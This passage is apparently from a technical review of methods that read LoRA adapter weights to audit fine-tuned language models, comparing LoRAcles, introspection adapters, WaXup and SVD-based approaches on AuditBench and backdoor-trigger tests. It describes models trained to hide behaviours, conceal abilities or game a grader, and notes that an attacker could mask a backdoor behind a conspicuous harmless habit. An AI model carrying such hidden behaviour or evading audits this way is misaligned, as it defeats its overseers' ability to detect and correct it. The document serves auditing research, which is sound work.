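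*LoRAcles* reports the best results so far on AuditBench. *blessed_run_2* (ceselder, 2026) gives figures for a LoRAcle for Qwen3-14B from April 2026. The LoRAcle produced six answers for each model. At least one answer was right for 44 of the 56 models (78.6%), and 56.0% of all answers were right. The breakdown by type of training doesn't match the total of 44, because its four percentages correspond to 10, 7, 8 and 6 models out of 14, or 31 in total. They average about 55%, close to the 56.0% for all answers, so they may be rates per answer.

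These scores may be somewhat too high. After training on documents, this LoRAcle was trained with reinforcement learning, using Claude Sonnet 4.6's grades of its answers as the reward. The same model graded the test, so the LoRAcle could have learned to write answers that this model grades highly. ceselder also chose this checkpoint because it did well on the test sets.

Naming a backdoor's trigger is harder than naming its effect. The backdoored model has to produce the effect, so its weights must contain the effect in a usable form, but it only has to recognise the trigger. Similarly, a program that checks a password against a scrambled copy can recognise the password without containing it in readable form. *LoRAcles* reports that its models are the first to name triggers defined by meaning with some success. ceselder's April checkpoint named the trigger at least once in four attempts for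 12 of 20 backdoors, and 30% of all attempts were right. After five rounds of reinforcement learning, the 12 had dropped to 7. With only 20 backdoors, it is hard to know how much of that drop is chance.

LoRAcles can also detect subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. For example, a model might come to like owls after training on lists of numbers written by another model that likes owls. Inspecting the data would not reveal the trait, so inspecting the weights is useful here.

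According to *LoRAcles*, performance rises smoothly as the number of training adapters grows to 100,000, though the method may need refinement to go further. A smaller experiment, *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, is less tidy:

| Training adapters | AuditBench answers that were right | Trigger answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 4.8% | 15.0% |
| 5,000 | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| 7,500 | 7.1% | 8.8% |
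| 10,000 | 8.9% | 6.2% |
| 25,000 | 9.8% | 6.2% |

The AuditBench score dips at 7,500, although the model card calls the trend "cleanly monotonic". The trigger scores fall, but they are based on only 20 backdoors. Runs with more adapters also had more training steps, so the experiment cannot separate the benefits of the two. All these AuditBench scores are far below the April checkpoint's 56.0%, which suggests that the later stages of training contributed much of the improvement.

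*LoRAcles* acknowledges that its models often hallucinate and that they report only the most salient change in behaviour, which makes them less useful for anything but narrow fine-tuning. The second limit matters most for security, because an attacker could train a conspicuous harmless habit into the same adapter as a backdoor, and an accurate description of the habit would then reassure the auditor.

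Narrow fine-tuning also makes the test models easier to describe than ordinary ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that it leaves strong biases in a model's activations, even on the first few tokens of random text, and that simple tools can use these biases to identify what the model was trained on. A high score on narrow test models may therefore be weak evidence that a method will work on an adapter trained on a broad mixture of data.

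### Letting the fine-tuned model describe itself

Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method from Goel and colleagues, trains a single rank-16 adapter to be attached to a fine-tuned model alongside the model's own update. The combined model then answers a question such as "What topic were you trained on?", so the method needs no separate representation of the weights. Refactoring the update does not change how the model behaves, and running the model also preserves the signs, pairings and strengths that direction tokens lose.

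They trained 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which made the model bring up a certain topic, such as basketball, only after a trigger containing a three-digit code. They trained the method on 4,660 of these and tested whether it could name the topics of the other 100 without being given the triggers. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| Method | Code as trigger | Invisible character at the start | Invisible character anywhere |
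|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| Guessing from its answers to 20 questions | 1.38 | 1.69 | 2.31 |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | 4.76 | 4.66 | 4.58 |

The method worked almost as well on the invisible-character triggers, which it had not been trained on. But when the target was the code itself instead of the topic, it did no better than guessing, which is consistent with the difficulty of naming triggers.

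In a second experiment, each adapter was trained on 100 invented news stories that shared a headline, which never appeared in the stories. The method recovered the headlines better than asking the fine-tuned model for a story and summarising it. However, an adapter trained to read weights in one experiment was essentially useless in the other, so training had produced two narrow skills.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to larger models and more varied behaviours. The models used for training fall into eight categories, including models that hide their abilities, models that play harmful roles and models that show a quirk only rarely. After ordinary training on correct descriptions, the introspection adapter goes through a second stage that reduces hallucination. It describes models held out from the first stage, a language model scores each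 description for accuracy from 1 to 10, and further training favours accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones.

Shenoy and colleagues tested the introspection adapter on AuditBench by giving it as a tool to a language-model agent that questions each model and makes ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter correctly described the behaviour at least once for 50 of the 56 models (89%). The agent's lower success rate fits Anthropic's finding that agents often use a tool too little, fail to separate its useful output from noise, or fail to turn evidence into the right hypothesis.

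Larger models describe themselves better. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct descriptions of held-out models rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without an introspection adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

False reports remain common. The introspection adapter reported hidden abilities in 15.8% of answers about AuditBench models that do not hide any, and in 33.0% of answers about two models that do. One such report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is hiding abilities. Another test used a model with 52 trained biases, all of which served the aim of getting high scores from an automatic grader. The adapter's reports identified 16 of the biases but never the aim.

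### Making more training examples by averaging

All these methods need many fine-tuned models with known descriptions. In *WaXup* (Google DeepMind, November 2026), Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé trained an introspection adapter on 520 models, which was too few. After 300 steps, the adapter had seen each model about 18 times and largely memorised the set. Its AuditBench score peaked around then and slipped afterwards.

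WaXup makes new training examples by averaging pairs of fine-tuned models. If two adapters have updates ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, the mixed model has the update

λΔW₁ + (1 − λ)ΔW₂

for a random λ between 0 and 1. A language model combines the two descriptions into one to serve as the correct answer. Since WaXup averages the full weights instead of the factors, it avoids the cross terms that spoil factor averaging.

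For each AuditBench model, Boëlle and colleagues measured the share of 50 answers that correctly identified the model's behaviour. With three quarters of the training examples mixed, the best score rose by 4.7 percentage points to about 20%, a relative gain of 31%. The score rose by 5.1 and 7.3 points on the two groups of models trained on transcripts. For models trained on documents, it rose by 3.7 points with one kind of training against confession and only 0.4 points with the other.

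Adding random noise to the weights did not help, and rescaling the updates at random helped only a little. The benefit of averaging updates therefore seems to come from combining behaviours, not just from varying the input. Boëlle and colleagues suggest that averaging would also work for LoRAcles. Each mixture would need a new SVD, since the average of two rank-16 updates can have rank 32. Averaging cannot create behaviours that are missing from the original models, so a varied training set is still needed.

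### Keeping only the strongest singular direction

An auditor can audit AuditBench models without a trained reader. The auditor keeps only the largest singular component of each update, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and asks the resulting model 15 questions designed to draw out a confession. An investigator then makes ten guesses from the answers.

The idea is that the hidden behaviour may lie mostly in the first singular piece, and the training against confession in the weaker ones. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, is between 1 and 2 for most of the updates and 13/9 ≈ 1.4 for the running example. Values this low show that one piece dominates, but not that this piece contains the behaviour.

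On Qwen3-14B versions of AuditBench, the method succeeded on 85 to 98% of the models trained on documents, but only 18 to 38% of those trained on transcripts, close to the baseline. Before the training against confession, the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour 59% of the time, and those trained on transcripts only 10.5%. Undoing that training could at best restore these rates. The documents describe the behaviour in words that a model can learn to repeat, whereas the transcripts only contain examples of it.

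The approach also depends on there being a single hidden behaviour. On the model with 52 biases, keeping one singular piece revealed none of them, and keeping either two or three pieces revealed three biases. Zhong and Raghunathan also use the leading singular directions without a trained reader, but they do so to monitor a running model.

### Recovering a whole document

A short description of an adapter may be enough to raise suspicion, but not to edit or replace the adapter. In *From LoRA to Language* (November 2026), Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues try to recover complete skill documents from adapters. These documents are instructions of a few hundred to a few thousand words that tell a language model how to do a kind of task, such as reviewing code. Some developers turn them into adapters to save space in the prompt, and then have no text to inspect.

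A judge model scores each recovered document against a fixed checklist of the original's key instructions. It gives one point for each instruction the document states in full and half a point for each partial match, so three full and two partial matches on a ten-item checklist would score 40%. A second measure is the share of the recovered document's instructions that the original does not support.

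| Method | Runs the adapter? | Instructions recovered | With the wrong adapter | Unsupported instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the training document that best matches the adapter | No | 26.9% | not given | 66% |
| Writing from keywords and retrieved lines | No | 22.3% | 1.6% | 54% |
| Writing from a learned encoding of the weights | No | 22.7% | 22.5% | 55% |
| Executing Writer, with retrieved text | Yes | 43.7% | 1.3% | 39% |
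| Executing Writer, adapter only | Yes | 38.7% | 1.5% | 39% |

The third row is an example of guessing. The writer's score is similar to the second method's, but swapping the adapter changes almost nothing. The writer had learned what skill documents usually contain and took only about one bit of information from the weights, whereas picking out one of the 11,000 training skills would require 13.4 bits.

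A separate network picked the right document from 237 candidates for all 37 test adapters, so the weights do contain information about which document each adapter corresponds to. But the updates for different skills had an average cosine similarity of 0.88, and only 11.6% of their squared size was specific to the skill. The Executing Writer addresses this by attaching the adapter to its base model and adding a small trained adapter that makes the combined model write the document, much as in Diff Interpretation Tuning.

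The failure of the learned encoding does not contradict *LoRAcles*, because naming a topic or a behaviour takes much less information than writing out a document. LoRAcles also use vectors that the base model can already interpret, and some were trained on far more adapters. Most of the adapters in this test came from a network that generates them from documents, which may make them more alike than adapters trained separately.

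The Executing Writer's success is also limited to adapters that had stored their document or had come from a network trained to store documents. The trained writers recovered 1 to 2% of the instructions from adapters that had learned only from answers shaped by the document, which is the more common case in practice.

For those adapters, Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues use an agent that runs the base and fine-tuned models on tasks and writes instructions based on how the two models differ. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, these instructions gave a model 58 to 71% of the adapter's improvement. They also raised the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B, which cannot load the adapter, from 5% to 55%. But where the right behaviour was easy to guess, an agent that learned from rewards alone, without the adapter, did just as well, so useful instructions do not prove that the information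 in them came from the adapter.

### How to score an answer in words

Scores on AuditBench are hard to compare because each method counts success differently.

| Method | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LoRAcle, April 2026 | One of 6 answers is right | 78.6% |
| The same LoRAcle | Share of answers that are right | 56.0% |
| Introspection adapter | At least one answer is right | 89% |
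| Introspection adapter with investigator | One of 10 guesses is right | 59% |
| Introspection adapter with WaXup | Share of 50 answers that are right | about 20% |
| Strongest singular direction, documents | One of 10 guesses is right | 85–98% |
| Strongest singular direction, transcripts | One of 10 guesses is right | 18–38% |

The base models also differ, but the number of attempts alone can greatly change a score. If each answer independently has a 3% chance of being right, at least one of 50 will be right 78% of the time. An auditor who doesn't already know the truth cannot tell which answer that is.

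Reporting two figures helps: the share of models with at least one right answer and the share of all answers that are right. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of answers that were right on the models identified at least once, which is about 71% for the April LoRAcle. ceselder's *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)* describes an earlier design for which the two figures were 48.2% and 13.1%, giving only 27%. An auditor could ask the April LoRAcle several times and trust the most frequent answer, but this would often fail with the earlier design.

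The wording of the correct answer also affects scores. ceselder warns that replacing AuditBench's official descriptions with loose paraphrases raises scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. A loose description such as "is too agreeable" is easier to match than "gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers". Judges also differ in strictness. Two judge models scored the same documents from the Executing Writer at 43.7% and 61.5%, a gap larger than many differences between methods.

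AuditBench has so few behaviours that an investigator could succeed by guessing. Someone who knew the 14 behaviours and picked ten at random would succeed on 71% of the models without examining any of them. The investigators are not given the list, but the benchmark is public, and some of its behaviours, such as flattery, are natural guesses about any language model.

One could measure this directly by giving the LoRAcle the direction tokens of a different AuditBench model and counting how often its answers still matched the original model's behaviour. Three of the other 55 models share that behaviour, so even a perfect LoRAcle would match about 5% of the time. Any higher rate would come from guesses that fit many models, and one could subtract it from the headline score. Published LoRAcle results include this swap test for the loss on document questions, where it revealed the failure on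 Olmo, but not for the AuditBench scores above.

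## Does a trained reader work on adapters unlike those it learned from?

Most of the scores so far come from test adapters made with the same recipe as the training adapters. Adapters on a public hub vary in rank, base model and which matrices they change, and many fine-tuned models are released as full sets of weights without an adapter. A reader (any network that takes adapter weights as input) can handle a new rank more easily if it respects the symmetry, but this does not help it with a new base model.

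### A new rank

A network that takes flattened factors has one input for every number in them. With m = n = 4096, the factors for each adapted matrix contain 32,768 numbers at rank 4 and 262,144 at rank 32, so a network built for one rank cannot take adapters of the other.

Padding the shorter file with zeros makes the lengths equal, but the numbers in the two files must also line up. In the face adapters of Grävinghoff and colleagues, a rank-1 file has 99,648 numbers and a rank-2 file has 199,296. If both are cut into tokens from the beginning, the hundredth token comes from a different part of the image generator in each. The researchers therefore reserved room for the rank-2 factors of every matrix and left half of it empty for rank-1 adapters.

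The full update ΔW avoids the problem because it is m by n at every rank. GL-net avoids it too, since the sizes of its learned matrices do not depend on r. W2T could in principle take any number of tokens per matrix, but all of Han and colleagues' adapters have rank 8.

A network that accepts adapters of a new rank may still predict badly at that rank. Putterman and colleagues trained their networks on rank-4 celebrity adapters, then predicted facial attributes from adapters with ranks between 1 and 32. GL-net and the network that took ΔW as input did well at most ranks but noticeably worse at rank 1. The network that took singular values as input generalised poorly. It had four inputs per matrix, so they gave it only the four largest values at higher ranks and set the unused inputs to zero at lower ranks.

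A calculation suggests why singular values transfer badly. An update with four singular values of 1 has a Frobenius norm of 2. An update with sixteen singular values of 0.5 has the same norm, but its top four alone have a norm of only 1. A network given only those four receives the same input as it would for an update half as large.

The drop at rank 1 is harder to interpret because a rank-1 update responds to only one input direction in each matrix, so it may contain less information about the face. Training a second GL-net on rank-1 adapters would show how much of the drop comes from the unfamiliar rank.

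The backdoor detectors described earlier follow the same pattern. Sun and colleagues' classifier on ΔW worked on adapters of new ranks, but Lelle's threshold on norms did not.

### Rank and scale

LoRA multiplies BA by α/r, so with a fixed α a higher rank means a smaller multiplier. The multiplier depends on the adapter's configuration file, so it is missing from the input of a reader that takes only the stored factors. Making the reader invariant to refactoring does not solve this, because refactoring changes neither the rank nor the multiplier.

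ceselder ran into trouble with scale when training LoRAcles for Qwen3-14B on adapters of many ranks. With the usual α/r, the multiplier at rank 1 was 32 times the multiplier at rank 32. The LoRAcle never learned to use the direction tokens. Its loss was about the same with another adapter's tokens as with the right ones, and it scored 0% on AuditBench.

The next version used α/√r, which varies only 5.7-fold between ranks 1 and 32. Dividing by √r makes sense because r unrelated pieces of equal strength have a combined norm √r times that of one piece. The gap in loss between wrong and right tokens grew from 0 to 0.49 over 3,100 training steps, and the AuditBench score reached 48.2%.

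ceselder blames the first failure on direction tokens of very different lengths. That can't be the full story if the first version, like the second, rescaled every token to length 1 before injecting it. The multiplier also affects how an adapter trains. Over a 32-fold range, some adapters may have learned too little and others may have become unstable, which would have left the LoRAcle with poor examples.

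ceselder also varied how many directions per matrix the working LoRAcle received from each AuditBench model. Training had used at most 32.

| Directions per matrix | Models described correctly at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 56 |
| 2 | 12 of 56 |
| 4 | 12 of 56 |
| 8 | 16 of 56 |
| 16 | 20 of 56 |
| 32 | 20 of 56 |
| 48 | 24 of 56 |
| 64 | 18 of 56 |

The differences are too small to support the model card's conclusion that the LoRAcle generalises beyond its training range at 48 directions and starts to degrade at 64. In another test with 32 directions, which produced the 48.2% figure, the same LoRAcle described 27 models correctly instead of 20. The rise from 5 models to 20 is more convincing and suggests that the weaker singular directions contain useful information. However, the test changes how much of each adapter the LoRAcle receives, not the rank used to train the adapter.

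### A new base model

The general linear symmetry acts on the r coordinates inside the adapter. The m output and n input coordinates belong to the base model, and a reader learns what they mean from adapters for that model.

Suppose a second base model is identical to the first except that its neurons are in a different order. An adapter with the same effect on it has the update PΔWRᵀ, where P and R are the permutation matrices that reorder the outputs and inputs. In the running example, swapping the first two output neurons gives

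```
( 3  0 )              ( 0  2 )
( 0  2 )   becomes    ( 3  0 )
( 0  0 )              ( 0  0 )
```

A GL-net with Φ = (1 0 0) and Ψ = (1 0) computes the top left entry, which changes from 3 to 0. The two adapters do the same thing, but the network gets different inputs, so its outputs can differ. Base models that start from different random weights differ by more than a reordering of neurons, since they may not have matching neurons.

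The singular values are still 3 and 2, so the reordering would not affect a reader that uses only these. But the typical size of singular values varies between base models, so the backdoor detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues needs separate calibration for each model.

Adapter sizes often do not match either. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* also covers FLUX.1-schnell, an image generator whose layer counts and dimensions differ from Stable Diffusion's. The study trains a separate detector for each base model, so its tests show whether the method works when retrained on another base model, not whether a trained detector transfers. Even adapters for the same base model can cover different matrices, so the study uses only the cross-attention layers that all its adapters share.

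### How far transfer has got

Han and colleagues tested transfer by training networks on celebrity adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and applying those networks, without further training, to adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The last row gives W2T's scores after training on adapters for 1.5.

| Network | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, raw factors | 11.5 | 43.9 | 52.3 |
| CNN, raw factors | 5.0 | 32.1 | 49.3 |
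| ViT, raw factors | 6.1 | 37.3 | 49.7 |
| GL-net | 46.4 | 73.7 | 89.2 |
| W2T | 48.1 | 73.8 | 89.2 |
| W2T, trained on 1.5 | 50.2 | 74.8 | 89.3 |

W2T's macro-F1 falls by about two points, while its AUROC barely falls. AUROC depends only on how the network ranks the adapters, but F1 also depends on the cut-off between yes and no. The F1 loss therefore probably comes mostly from cut-offs that suit version 1.4, and a small set of labelled adapters for 1.5 might be enough to correct them. The CNN had found a weak signal in raw factors on version 1.4, but this signal disappeared on 1.5.

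This is an easy test of transfer because both base models come from further training of the same checkpoint, Stable Diffusion 1.2, so they have the same architecture and their neurons are in the same order. The result is good evidence that a reader can still work after moderate further training of the base model, but it doesn't show whether a reader would transfer between base models trained separately.

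In 2024, Putterman and colleagues left transfer between base models to future work. The 2025 version of their paper reports that networks trained on adapters for one model "can effectively generalize" to adapters for other models in the same family. The significance of this result depends on what "family" means. The models may share an ancestor, as the two versions of Stable Diffusion do, or only a name and a general design, like the different sizes of Qwen2. Transfer between sizes would be much more impressive, because GL-net's learned matrices would not fit updates of another width without modification.

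Transfer between siblings is still useful, because people often fine-tune a popular model and then make adapters for the result. For instance, the weights2weights face adapters were made for Realistic Vision 5.1, a community fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.5. One reader might work on adapters for many such fine-tunes. A harder test would use two base models with the same architecture but different random initializations. If the reader failed that test, one could try to estimate matrices like P and R by comparing the two models' activations on the same inputs, then use them to translate each adapter before reading it.

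A LoRAcle works only with the base model it was trained for, so each new base model has needed its own.

### Full fine-tuning

A fully fine-tuned model has no factors to read. Someone who has both models can subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned ones to get ΔW, which usually has full rank. The model card of the *LoRAcle* for Qwen3-Coder-30B gives a recipe for this case:

1. Take the SVD of each weight difference and keep the 16 largest pieces.
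2. Split these pieces into factors B and A.
3. Compute direction tokens as for any rank-16 adapter.

The result is the closest rank-16 matrix to ΔW in the Frobenius norm, and the squared error is the sum of the squares of the singular values left out. Cutting the running example to rank 1 keeps the singular value 3 and drops the 2, which preserves 9/13 of the squared size, or 69%. If a 4096 by 4096 change had 4,096 equal singular values, keeping 16 of them would preserve only 0.4%.

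A fine-tune cut down to low rank may not keep all of its behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, from a workshop at ICML 2026, argues that fine-tuning concentrates changes in behaviour in the leading singular direction. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, whose results for keeping only one piece were described earlier, supports this for AuditBench models trained on documents but not for those trained on transcripts. AuditBench models are LoRA fine-tunes, whose updates have low rank by construction, so cutting a full fine-tune to low rank could lose more of the behaviour.

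LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in more than rank. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the SVDs of the fine-tuned weight matrices, W + ΔW. LoRA adds strong new singular directions unlike any in the base model, and full fine-tuning does not. A reader trained on adapters may have learned to rely on such directions.

*LoRAcles* reports that its models, which learn from adapters, can describe "some learned behaviors" of a fully fine-tuned model from its weights. This is encouraging, but the claim is modest. The LoRAcle for Qwen3-Coder accepts weight differences from full fine-tuning but had none in its training data.

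SVD truncation can't be the only obstacle, because the method of Goel and colleagues runs the fine-tuned model with its complete update and still has trouble with full fine-tunes. After training only on rank-1 updates, it did well on higher-rank adapters but worse on full fine-tunes. The obvious thing to try is adding some full fine-tunes to the training set, although each takes far more storage than an adapter.

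### Merged adapters

People also add an adapter's update into the base weights and publish the result as an ordinary model. Subtracting the base weights recovers the update, apart from rounding error. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounding can change a weight of 0.02 by about 0.00006, which is about the size of the entries in a small update.

But rounding errors are spread over thousands of directions, while the update is concentrated in a few. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix with weights of about that size, the largest singular value of the rounding error would be around 0.005. An update whose entries are typically 0.0001 has a Frobenius norm of about 0.4. An SVD should therefore recover the update's strong components well and lose only the very weak ones. This requires knowing the exact base model, and public files are often labeled with the wrong one.

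A merge of several adapters is harder to read, because the SVD of the summed updates need not contain the pieces of any one adapter. Take two rank-1 updates u₁u₁ᵀ and u₂u₂ᵀ with u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.8, 0.6):

```
( 1  0 )     ( 0.64  0.48 )     ( 1.64  0.48 )
( 0  0 )  +  ( 0.48  0.36 )  =  ( 0.48  0.36 )
```

The sum has singular values 1.8 and 0.2. Its stronger direction lies halfway between u₁ and u₂, and its weaker one lies along their difference. W2T and LoRAcles would get these two directions as input, neither of which belongs to an original adapter. With a single equivariant layer, GL-net's sketch of the sum is the sum of the two sketches, so GL-net might work better on the sum, but the network after the sketch has still learned only from single adapters.

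Han and colleagues acknowledge that W2T does not yet handle merged adapters or models that use several adapters at once. One could merge pairs of training adapters and combine their labels, much as Boëlle and colleagues do for models that describe themselves.

### Larger base models

Before adapters, most networks that read weights took small networks as input, with between 5,000 and about 4 million parameters. Low-rank factors make much larger models practical as input. The table gives the sizes used in Putterman and colleagues' GPT-3 timings, with rank-4 factors for one matrix per layer.

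| | Smallest GPT-3 | Largest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the base model | 125 million | 175 billion |
| Layers | 12 | 96 |
| Width | 768 | 12,288 |
| Numbers in the factors | 73,728 | 9.4 million |
| Numbers in the full updates | 7.1 million | 14.5 billion |

The largest base model is 1,400 times the size of the smallest, but its factors are only 128 times as large, because their size is proportional to the model's width and not to its square. At 32 bits per number, the full updates for the largest model take 58 GB per adapter, so the network on ΔW ran out of memory. For the other designs, the prediction step was barely slower for large models than small ones.

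These timings cover very little of the model, since an adapter for a current language model often changes seven matrices per layer. For LoRAcles, the added computation comes from a longer prompt, which grows from 5,376 direction tokens for the 48-layer Qwen3-Coder to 7,168 for the 64-layer Olmo.

### What the training adapters cost

Reading one adapter takes little compute, but training the reader first requires thousands of adapters for the same base model. Putterman and colleagues made 7,946 for their 2024 experiments. Duszenko and Bielak made 100,000 for Stable Diffusion, ceselder used 27,398 for Olmo, and *LoRAcles* used up to 100,000.

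One can estimate when this saves compute for predicting CLIP scores. A celebrity adapter took 150 training steps on average, with one or two images per step. A training step on one image takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so training an adapter takes roughly 675 passes. Measuring its CLIP score takes another 660.

```
cost of 3,900 labelled adapters     3,900 × (675 + 660)  ≈ 5.2 million passes
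saving per new adapter                                     660 passes
adapters needed to break even       5.2 million / 660    ≈ 7,900
```

A hub with tens of thousands of adapters for one base model would save work by training a reader, while a laboratory with a few hundred would do better to measure them all. Using published adapters would remove the need to train new ones, but labelling them would still require running the models.

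Each training example for a LoRAcle takes little work to make. For Qwen3-Coder, each of about 13,400 training adapters took only 16 steps, and the documents it was trained on supplied the answers. Making the full set still took about 214,000 training steps on a 30-billion-parameter model, before the LoRAcle itself was trained on a single GPU. A second base model needs a new set of adapters, which is the main practical reason to care about transfer.

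### No common test

Ettling, Falk and colleagues argue for shared benchmarks in the NeurIPS 2026 position paper *Weight space learning needs to unify benchmarking!* One reason, given in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), is that most evaluations use collections of small networks that are very different from the models people deploy. One of the standard collections in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) has more than 1.7 million networks, each with three convolutional layers.

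*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* also criticises an existing collection of larger image classifiers because the models differ only in their random seed, so predicting a property from their weights mostly means predicting the effects of chance. The paper offers four new collections, including two with deliberately varied training settings, but they contain whole image networks and no adapters.

When training settings vary across adapters, a network may predict accuracy from traces of those settings, as probably happened with the Qwen2 adapters. A shared benchmark for adapters would need some collections with fixed settings and some with varied ones, along with a baseline that predicts from the settings alone. It should also keep all adapters for one person or subject together in either the training set or the test set.

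Without a common test, the same design can score very differently in two papers. Putterman and colleagues report an R² of 0.987 for GL-net's predictions of accuracy on ARC-Challenge. In Han and colleagues' experiments, GL-net's predictions for ARC-Easy had a correlation of 0.93 with the true accuracies, so their R² was at most 0.86, the square of the correlation. The experiments differ in base model, rank, training settings, questions and GL-net's configuration, so one can't tell which of these caused the gap. Comparing methods within one paper's table is safer than comparing the best figures from two papers.

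Backdoor detection has the same problem. Nobody seems to have run Sun and colleagues' classifier, the twenty-number detector and Lelle's norms on the same adapters, so their nearly perfect scores do not show which is best. Testing each detector on the adapters made for the other two would need no new fine-tuning where the base models match.
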